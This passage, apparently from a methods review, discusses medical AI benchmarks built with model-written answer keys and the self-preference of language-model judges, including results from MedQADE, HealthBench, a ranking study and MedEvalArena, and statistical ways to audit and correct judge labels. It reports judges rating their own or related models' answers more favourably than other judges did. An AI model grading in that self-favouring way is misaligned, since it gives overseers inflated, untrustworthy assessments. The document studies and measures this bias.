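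If both families wrote options, all ten actions would be in the key and each family would score 80%. But if a filter from family A then discarded the two actions that only family B had proposed, the scores would return to 100% for A and 75% for B. Using several model families to write the options may therefore not help if one family decides which to keep.

The key can be biased in this way even if no judge favours its own answers during scoring. This bias may share some causes with self-preference, but the adjusted measure would miss it. If every judge scored answers against the same incomplete key, they would all give family A the same undeserved lead, so the excess would be zero.

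There is some evidence for the first step. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test. In Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little training data, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even on different topics. In English, the models' texts were about equally varied and had few distinctive patterns. Most of the medical benchmarks discussed so far are in English, so distinctive wording may be a minor problem for them. The study did not cover clinical habits, such as how readily a model orders a scan.

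The evidence for the second step is only indirect. Judges favour predictable text and text from their own model family when they choose the better of two answers, but filtering and merging are different tasks. Builders could test for bias by having physicians rate a sample of options before filtering, then checking whether the filter discards a larger share of the options rated appropriate when they come from unrelated models than when they come from related ones.

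Some builders work as the third step describes. NOHARM's physicians, for instance, rated only the options left after merging. But those options came from four developers' models, so NOHARM is less exposed to self-preference than a benchmark built with a single family of models.

The fourth step also assumes that the models being tested resemble the ones that wrote the options. The tested models are often newer, and a developer can change the clinical choices a model tends to make between versions. Any advantage for the models that wrote the options might therefore fade as newer versions replace them, but errors in the key would remain.

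### Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

Two studies test the conclusion directly, though neither uses medical questions. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, including the answer keys. For each test, they divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A model's bias was this relative score on its own test minus its relative score on a human-made test. For example, if a model scored 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-made one, and the reference average was 60% on both, its bias would be 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10.

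The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The researchers then measured three possible causes separately:

| Possible cause | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human questions with the model's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
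| Wording | Human questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong labels had by far the largest effect. The cause was the same kind of shared error that could have raised GPT-4's score on MedCalc-Bench. The figures for topics are less reliable than the others because o3-mini did the annotation instead of humans.

Xu and colleagues separated the effect of writing a test from that of judging the translations. They ranked the three models from first to third on each test. When an independent program scored the translations, a model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test than on tests by the other two. When each model both wrote the test and judged the translations, the advantage grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and on average every model ranked itself first.

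These results come from translation into English from languages that the models knew poorly. When the models wrote the source texts in English, the advantage was small or absent. In a separate test with general English prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself 0.2 places higher than the others ranked it. Self-preference might therefore be small in a benchmark of English medical questions, but could be larger in one in a language such as Kinyarwanda.

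Having several models write the tests seems to help. After Yuan and colleagues corrected for all three causes within each test, the bias in mathematics was still 0.100. Combining tests from several models reduced it to 0.022. This result is encouraging for benchmarks such as NOHARM, but the tests had one correct answer per question, so they could not show what happens when an answer key omits some of several appropriate actions.

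### What clinician review can repair

Clinicians can correct wrong labels, the largest cause of bias in the study by Yuan and colleagues. If physicians rate each option independently and well, a model can no longer benefit from mistakes it made while writing the key. But a human check missed the impossible albumin level in MedCalc-Bench, and a plausible mistake would be harder to notice.

Clinicians can restore a good option that a related model discarded or merged into another only if the builders also show them the original list. Options that no model proposed are harder to recover, because clinicians would have to think of them themselves, and a long, sensible list may make them think nothing is missing. Asking clinicians for additions helps only partly. The two clinicians who edited the keys in *Green Shielding* rarely added the same diagnosis, so a single reviewer would probably leave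 many gaps.

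## Experiments on self-preference in medical evaluation

Most of the self-preference experiments described so far used news summaries, mathematics, translation or computer code. Several teams have since tested medical answers, and their results conflict. In a South African study, Rouillard and colleagues found that none of their three judges favoured diagnoses from its own model or developer. Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

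### MedQADE: ten physicians and nine judges

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) has the most physician labels of any of these studies. The researchers started with digital flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each card has a sentence with one gap for a word or short term, such as "insulin" for the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Five models filled the gaps on 26,598 cards, and the researchers chose 3,800 of these cards for a benchmark called MedQADE. On four-fifths of the chosen cards, no model had reproduced the card's answer exactly, so comparing the text was not enough to grade the models' answers.

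Ten physicians marked the models' answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. All ten rated the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each of the other 3,600 questions, and the tenth physician added a rating whenever those two left an answer undecided. Accuracy based on the majority labels ranged from 17.8% for Gemma 3 4B to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

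Nine judges, including the five models that had answered the questions, then rated all 19,000 answers under the same rules. Like the physicians, they received the card's own answer as guidance.

On the 200 shared questions, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612. Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average of 0.709. This is the fairer standard for judges, because their ratings are also compared with a majority. Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge at 0.694, followed by GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.616, and Gemma 3 4B was last at 0.327. The best jury the researchers could assemble scored 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they had selected it on the same 200 questions.

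These figures are good, but the task was fairly easy for a judge because the answers were only a few words long and the prompt included the correct answer.

To measure self-preference, the researchers counted a "correct" rating as 1 and an "incorrect" rating as 0, and compared ratings of the same answers:

bias = (judge's average rating of its own answers) − (average rating of those answers by judges from other families)

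Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B rated its own answers 4.4 points lower than unrelated judges did. Judges also favoured related models in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points lower than unrelated judges did. None of the 11 confidence intervals included zero. Biases of this size could change a ranking, since the two most accurate models according to the physicians' labels were only 9.4 points apart.

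However, part of the difference could be due to leniency toward all answers, which the adjusted measure from K-Bench removes but the MedQADE measure does not. Qwen3-4B might likewise score all answers strictly, not just its own.

The comparison also does not show which judge was right. If Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts one of its own answers and the unrelated judges reject it, physicians might agree with Gemini. The average for the unrelated judges gives Gemma 3 4B, which agreed poorly with physicians, as much weight as GPT-5.4 Mini. Physicians reached a majority on 98% of the 19,000 answers, so researchers could answer this question by calculating each judge's self-preference ratio from the physicians' labels.

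### Judges that never abstain

Physicians abstained more often on questions they considered difficult. Most of the judges hardly ever abstained, and the two that agreed best with physicians never did in 19,000 ratings each.

| Share of ratings that were abstentions | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
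| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

A low abstention rate is not necessarily a fault. The instructions reserved abstention for a lack of expertise, and a model trained on all of medicine may have less reason to abstain than a neurologist given a question about children's diseases. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the shared answers. At that rate it would disagree on about 2,300 of the 19,000 answers, and reviewers could not tell which ones from its ratings.

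The weakest judges did abstain, but not very usefully. Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on easy questions than on hard ones, so sending its abstentions to a physician would not have singled out the difficult cases. Philipp and colleagues point out that abstaining helps only when the judge would otherwise have misjudged the answer, but they did not test whether this was the case.

### Ranking eight answers to the same question

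Ansari and colleagues avoided the problem of leniency by having judges rank answers. They used 620 questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a medical search service, while working. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then judged all eight answers together without being told which model had written each one. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

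rank bias = (average rank of the answer from the other seven judges) − (rank from its own judge)

A positive value means that the judge placed its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average places in the table below are calculated from how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from other judges | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
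|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra looks strongly biased towards itself by rank and against itself by score. The score bias is the judge's score for its own answers minus the other judges' average score for them. Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 out of 5, while the other judges gave them about 4.4. It still ranked its own answers near the top, presumably because it gave its competitors even lower scores.

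Qwen3.5-122B showed the opposite pattern, scoring its own answers 0.64 points higher than other judges did but ranking them about sixth. A researcher who looked only at scores would conclude that Terra underrates its own answers and that Qwen3.5-122B is badly biased toward its own. Ranks are the better guide for a benchmark meant to compare models, because a judge's general strictness cannot change them. However, the judges did not have to rank answers in the order of their scores, so some of the discrepancy between Terra's scores and ranks may come from inconsistency.

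The maximum possible rank bias is also smaller for strong models. Other judges ranked Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain at most about one place by always ranking itself first. It ranked itself first almost every time, and its bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum. Its position in the middle of the table may therefore understate its preference for its own answers.

Ansari and colleagues then varied the set-up to look for a cause. Removing the five criteria and asking only for a ranking left the average bias at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places on a sample of 200, so hiding the names offers little protection. The bias varied much more between judges than between medical specialties, where the differences were no larger than expected by chance.

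In a second experiment, the same models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations. The average bias was about half as large as in the first, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

The main gap in this evidence is that physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to disagree with the others. But it is unlikely that all eight were right about their own answers and wrong about everyone else's. A more plausible defence is that each model writes and grades answers by its own standard. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might write cautious answers and also score caution highly. Such a difference in standards would not be favouritism, but it would distort a benchmark in the same way.

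### Clinicians' criteria on HealthBench

Specific criteria leave a judge less room to apply its own standards. Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, to test whether such criteria prevent self-preference in medical evaluation. Twelve models responded to the conversations and judged one another's responses, one criterion at a time.

HealthBench has no correct verdicts for these new answers, so the researchers calculated the self-preference ratio against the majority vote of five large models from different families. They also measured how many points a judge added to its own score on a 100-point scale, after correcting for its average leniency across all 12 models.

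| Judge | Wrongly favourable verdicts: own answers | Wrongly favourable verdicts: unrelated models | Ratio | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

GPT-5 had the highest ratio of the 12 judges, but Gemma 3 4B had the largest bonus from grading itself. A ratio of 1.16 has a large effect on Gemma's score because Gemma makes many mistakes. GPT-5 makes few mistakes, so its bonus is smaller, but it can still matter when GPT-5 is compared with models of similar quality. Self-preference was not universal, since the two Llama models graded themselves less leniently than they graded other models.

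The choice of reference affected the results. One of the five voters was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so the majority could share some of GPT-5's preferences. When Pombal and colleagues left out the votes of each judge's own family, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 1.00, which indicates no bias, to 1.26. The ratios for Claude and Llama models hardly changed.

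A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak model's, which would lead any judge to overlook them. Comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality lowered its ratio to 1.38. Comparing it with single rivals on criteria that both had failed gave ratios between 1.30 and 1.46. The difficulty of spotting mistakes therefore explains some of GPT-5's apparent bias, but probably less than half.

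Pombal and colleagues also tested which kinds of criteria made the bias worse, using a statistical model that separates a criterion's general difficulty from its extra effect when the judge grades its own answers. An odds ratio of 2 means that a kind of criterion raises the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict twice as much for the judge's own answers as for other models' answers.

| Type of criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
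|---|---|---|
| Conversations about communication | 6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Criteria that describe a fault | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |

The effect for communication is probably positive, but the estimate is imprecise. Errors on emergency referrals are more worrying, because wrongly accepting an answer that should have sent the patient to hospital could hide a serious danger. Criteria that deduct points for a fault, such as being too wordy, increased self-preference only slightly. Neither the length of a criterion nor whether it tested accuracy or completeness made a clear difference.

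The reference is still a vote among models, so these figures show how far a judge departs from other models and not from clinicians.

### Preferring model-written answers to human ones

Some experiments test whether models prefer model-written answers to human-written ones, which is a broader preference than favouring their own. *The Unreliable Judges* (2026) had 71 human experts and six models evaluate free-text answers. The model judges strongly favoured model-written answers, although neither they nor the experts could reliably identify which answers a model had written.

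Length seems to have caused the preference. Model judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with a more varied vocabulary, but the experts did not. Directly altering the judges' internal activity showed that wordiness was a major cause of the preference. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, short answers lost their high scores but long ones kept them, so the judges were clearly not assessing the medical quality of the long answers.

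Length could also contribute to the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured. In their experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. Every judge ranked the same answers, so a preference for length would cancel out if all judges shared it equally. But a model that writes long answers and has a stronger preference for them than other judges would rank its own answers higher than those judges would.

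Judges do differ in how strongly length affects their ratings. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Rwandan study, in which five models and six clinicians rated answers to health workers' questions. For each standard increase in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.2 for GPT-5 and the clinicians. However, length cannot fully explain Ansari and colleagues' results, because their judges showed less self-preference on unusually long answers to single questions, though more on unusually long conversations.

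The Rwandan results also give reason to doubt that clinicians are a neutral standard. Clinician raters favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any model favoured answers from its own model family.

| Evaluator | Odds ratio for a higher rating of its own group's answers |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.66 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 |
| MedGemma | 0.79 |

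The clinicians may have been right, since a Rwandan doctor probably knows better than a model which drugs a village clinic stocks, and a colleague would notice that knowledge. But the clinicians may also have recognised a familiar style and trusted it.

An older experiment shows how easily a general preference can look like self-preference. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4 scored a GPT-4-based system's replies to patients higher than clinicians' replies. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 was recognising its own work, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also preferred the GPT-4-based replies. All three may have liked something that models' replies have in common, or the replies may have been better.

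### When models write and validate an exam

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *MedEvalArena*, tested models for bias as they built a benchmark. Six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of American specialty examinations. The same six then judged as a panel whether each question was logically valid and medically accurate. Each model kept writing until the panel had accepted 50 of its questions, and all six took the resulting 300-question exam.

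| Developer of the model that wrote the questions | Share the panel accepted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% |
| Google | 92.3% |
| Anthropic | 83.3% |
| Moonshot | 63.8% |
| xAI | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 46.0% |

The researchers estimated how much more likely judges were to accept questions from their own model family. The estimates ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, and none was statistically significant after a correction for testing several models. The lack of significance is weak evidence that the bias was absent, because no estimate was negative and an 11-point advantage would be substantial if it were real. However, the panel had six members, so one biased judge could decide only close votes.

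The exam included the same number of questions from each model family, so a biased panel could not fill it with one model's work. Bias could still have affected which questions were accepted. A model that judges its own questions leniently might help a faulty one get accepted, then be marked correct in the exam for choosing the same wrong answer as the key. The clearest sign would be higher accuracy on a model's own 50 questions than on the other 250. But at the accuracies in this exam, a score on 50 questions is uncertain by about nine points either way, so only a large advantage would be visible.

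The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the whole exam, and the differences were not statistically significant. Five physicians answered 90 of the questions and averaged 85.6%, compared with 94.4% for the models as a group. That difference was not significant either, and mistakes shared by the models may have inflated it, because the models wrote the answer key and decided which questions were valid.

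### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the judges saw, how they expressed their opinions and what the researchers compared them with.

| Experiment | Guidance for the judge | Form of judgment | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouillard and colleagues | Experts' diagnosis and reasoning | Score from 1 to 5 | Diagnoses from other models | No self-preference found |
| Philipp and colleagues | A reference answer | Correct or incorrect | Unrelated judges, same answers | 4 of 5 favoured themselves |
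| Pombal and colleagues | Clinicians' criteria | Met or not met | Vote of five models | Mixed; strongest ratio for GPT-5 |
| Ansari and colleagues | General criteria | Ranking of eight answers | Seven other judges, same answers | 8 of 8 favoured themselves |

Giving a judge an expert's answer for comparison probably reduces self-preference. The South African judges compared each diagnosis with the panel's, which limited the influence of their own preferences. NOHARM's grader is similarly constrained, and Wu and colleagues also checked it with a reviewer from another developer. Ansari and colleagues' judges had no expert answer for comparison and showed the most consistent bias.

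A reference answer does not fully prevent self-preference. The MedQADE judges had one and still seemed to favour their own answers, perhaps because their instructions described it as guidance and told them not to grade against it. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether answers to French medical questions had the same meaning as a reference. The judges' agreement with experts still depended heavily on which model had written the answer. This shows that the answering model's style can influence a judge even when the judge has the correct answer, though the effect is not necessarily self-preference.

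Ranking makes a small self-preference look large. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, the models ranked second to sixth had average scores within 0.25 points of one another on the five-point scale. A judge that gave its own answer an extra 0.25 points could therefore move it up several places. Pombal and colleagues found a similar effect outside medicine. On the test of simple instructions, self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked criteria or gave an overall score.

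The South African experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest bias in scores. If each model wrote 40 to 50 of the 300 diagnoses, and a judge's scores typically differed from the panel's by about one point after allowing for the judge's strictness, the judge's average error for one model would be uncertain by about ±0.3 points. Half of Ansari and colleagues' judges had a score bias of about that size or smaller, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the largest bias by rank. The results of the two experiments may therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

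The strength of the judge explains less of the self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-5, the model with the best answers, had the largest ratio, but the smallest Gemma model had the largest bonus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the more accurate judges and showed no significant bias by ratio. On the instruction test, more reasoning made Claude more accurate but raised its ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6.

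OpenAI's models stand out for self-preference more than strong models in general do. They had the largest bias in Ansari and colleagues' ranking experiment, in K-Bench, and on HealthBench when bias was measured as a ratio. This matters because most healthcare studies use OpenAI models as judges. However, Gemini favoured its own family of models more than GPT-5 did in Rwanda, and o3 showed no bias in South Africa.

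The measured bias depends on the baseline. The MedQADE measure includes general leniency, so its estimates of 8 to 16 points are probably too high for some judges. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* found that judges gave somewhat higher scores to models from their own family, but attributed this to generous scoring in general rather than favouritism. A baseline vote that includes models from the judge's own family can hide a real bias, as it did for gpt-oss-120B.

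Ranking and the choice of baseline seem to explain much of the disagreement, and access to an expert's answer some of the rest. MedQADE could help separate these effects if researchers reran its nine judges on the same answers, with and without the reference answer, and had them both grade and rank. They could then compare the self-preference ratios, using the physicians' labels to decide what counts as a mistake. Physicians marked more than 1,200 of each model's answers incorrect, which is enough to detect a bias of about three percentage points.

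## Auditing and correcting labels made by models

Few benchmark builders can pay clinicians to check every label that a model has made. With a few hundred clinician labels, builders can still estimate how much of an answer key is wrong, find many of the wrong entries, or correct a score for the judge's mistakes. These uses call for different samples, so builders need to choose a use before the clinicians start.

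### Random samples and disagreements

Suppose a model has made 2,000 labels, 116 of them (5.8%) wrong, and a physician has time to review 200. A random sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors, and its error rate would estimate the rate for all 2,000 labels to within about three percentage points.

Suppose a second model relabels all 2,000 items and disagrees with the first on 200, and 80 of those 200 original labels are wrong. Reviewing the 200 disagreements would find those 80 errors but miss the 36 on which the models agree. The 40% error rate among the disagreements also can't be used to estimate the error rate among the other 1,800 labels. The MedCalc-Bench audit had the same limitation.

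A better plan is to draw a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size:

| Group | Labels | Reviewed | Errors found | Labels each review stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 200 | 100 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Models agree | 1,800 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 36 |

The estimate is again 116 errors, with a margin of about 2.5 points, and the physician finds 42 errors instead of 12. The estimate is most sensitive to the second row, where one more error would raise the estimated error rate by 0.9 points.

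*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used both kinds of review. Clinicians first reviewed answers that the main judge had called unsafe and Claude Sonnet had called safe. They agreed with Sonnet on all 46 answers they could decide. This showed that the main judge raised false alarms, but not how many unsafe answers it missed. Clinicians therefore reviewed 72 more answers, chosen by type of question and prompt, not by any judge's label. The main judge caught all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe, but correctly passed only 55% of the safe ones. With only six unsafe answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 61% to 100%.

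Reviewers should not see the model's label before they decide. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which is not about medicine, showed reviewers the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases them towards agreeing with it.

### Auditing merged options

The same design works for merging, but false merges and missed merges need separate samples. A physician can check for false merges by reading the case and the original wordings behind each sampled option.

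Sampling whole options is better than sampling pairs of wordings, because the largest groups would dominate a sample of pairs. An option that combines ten wordings contains 45 pairs, while one that combines two contains only one. Builders can sample more of the options whose wordings differ in a number, a side of the body or a word such as "without", then weight the results to correct for the heavier sampling.

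Missed merges are harder to estimate because they are rare among many pairs. NOHARM's roughly 42 final options per case make 861 pairs, or about 86,000 over 100 cases. Suppose an embedding model flags 2,000 pairs as similar, and a physician reviews 200 of these and 200 of the rest. If the physician finds 30 duplicates among the similar pairs and none among the others, the estimate is 300 missed merges. But finding none in 200 is compatible with a duplicate rate of 1.5% among the remaining pairs, which would mean more than 1,200 further duplicates.

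Reading whole lists of options is a more efficient way to find duplicates than checking pairs one by one. A physician who reads the final options for 20 randomly chosen cases reads about 840 lines but can compare more than 17,000 pairs. The physician may overlook some duplicates in a long list, so builders could also have the similar pairs checked individually.

### Correcting a score for an imperfect judge

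Clinician labels can also correct a benchmark score without changing any individual judgment. The correction needs two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The judge's passes include some answers of each kind:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

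Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

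Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and it passes 75% of a model's answers. The model's true rate of correct answers is (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 69%. The same judge would underrate a model with a true rate above about 86%, because the correct answers it fails would outnumber the incorrect ones it passes. It would also shrink every gap between models to 65% of its true size.

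The corrected score is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes 30% of answers, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, half of them correct. Specificity is difficult to estimate for strong models because they give few incorrect answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three negative labels for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

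The clinical safety study shows how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. Its figures imply that the judge flagged about half of the second set of answers, although clinicians considered only 9% unsafe. If the judge flagged half of another set, the formula would estimate that 9% of those answers were unsafe too. But that estimate could range from 0% to 25% across the confidence interval for the judge's specificity (0.42 to 0.67).

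Sometimes it is better to drop the judge and have clinicians grade a sample of answers. Lee and colleagues compared using the same number of human labels to correct a judge's score and to grade answers directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected score can be more precise than human grading alone, even if the judge grades unlimited answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, their condition gives a threshold of about 0.93. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

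### Separate error rates for each tested model

Researchers might hope to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Self-preference makes this unsafe. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.70 for most models but 0.50 for models from its own family. Two models with the same true rate of 69% would then get different scores:

| | Unrelated model | Judge's own family |
|---|---|---|
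| True rate | 69% | 69% |
| Specificity of the judge | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Observed rate | 75% | 81% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.70 | 69% | 79% |
| Corrected with its own specificity | 69% | 69% |

Correcting both scores with the unrelated model's specificity widens the false lead from six points to almost ten, because the formula divides any remaining error by 0.65.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a model judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Uncorrected scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.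 When the same formula used separate error rates for each model, the interval was too wide to be useful.

Gemma 4 31B, also used as a judge, underrated Gemma 3 as well, although the two are related. Error rates can therefore differ between models for reasons other than family preference. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each tested model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify applying the same error rates across models. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen.

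### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a score more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few reliable measurements. For a benchmark, the judge grades every answer and clinicians grade a random sample:

estimate = (judge's average on all answers) − (average of judge's score minus clinicians' score on the sample)

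The term after the minus sign estimates the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 75% of 5,000 answers from one model. Physicians grade 200 of them and pass 138, while the judge passes 150 of the same 200. The judge is therefore six points too generous, and the estimate is 69%. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_j / N)

where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between the judge's and clinicians' scores, σ²_j is the variance of the judge's scores, and n and N are the numbers of answers graded by clinicians and by the judge alone. If the judge wrongly passed 19 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 7, the methods compare as follows:

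| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' 200 grades alone | 69% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69% | ±5.1 points |
| Correction formula | 69% | ±7.0 points |

The correction formula does worst here because it uses the sample only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use the physicians' pass rate. This becomes an advantage when the labelled answers come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that the formula, unlike prediction-powered inference, remains unbiased if the labelled set has a different share of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same.

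Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but they assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population and that the judge is independent of both. Using physicians' labels to improve a judge can be worthwhile. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), training a small judge on 93 physician-scored responses raised its agreement with physicians on a diagnostic task from 46% to 61%. But the judge is then no longer independent of those responses, so researchers need newly labelled ones to estimate its errors fairly.

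A later version, PPI++, gives a poor judge's scores less weight, so they do little harm to precision. It was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, but on the biology questions it estimated Gemma's lead over Qwen at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses a closely related method to plan how many labels to buy. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, and the judge rates N answers, the number of human ratings needed is about

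n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n* / N)

where R² is the squared correlation between the judge's and humans' ratings. With an R² of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings do the work of 200 human ratings. No number of model ratings can bring the requirement below 60.

Judges may save less human labelling in medicine. An R² of 0.7 means a correlation of about 0.84, but the review of 134 healthcare studies found a median of 0.69, which would raise the number of items people must label from 65 to about 110. Kim also suggests sending people more of the items that the judge rates poorly. In one of Kim's examples, this reduces the number to 94, but a uniform sample would need only about 101 by the same formula, so most of the saving comes from having the judge's ratings rather than from choosing which items people label.

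### The alternative annotator test

Correcting a score doesn't show whether a model can take an annotator's place in building the key. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for that decision. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For three physicians, it works like this:

1. Set aside one physician and compare that physician's label on each item with the other two physicians' labels.
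2. Compare the model's label with the same two physicians' labels.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the physician, and how often the physician does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the physician's share minus a margin, which is 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat for the other physicians, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

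The margin reflects the lower cost of a model, and it is generous. Suppose a model does at least as well as each physician on 75% of items, while each physician does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model is worse than all three physicians but would pass with enough items. That may be acceptable for grouping topics, but benchmark builders should probably choose a smaller margin for deciding which actions are dangerous.

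Calderon and colleagues tested up to six models on ten datasets. One dataset involved rating features of skin lesions, and two of the four models tested on it passed. All four passed on colour features but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders, which doctors use to spot melanoma. Benchmark builders should therefore test a model separately on each kind of label it will make.

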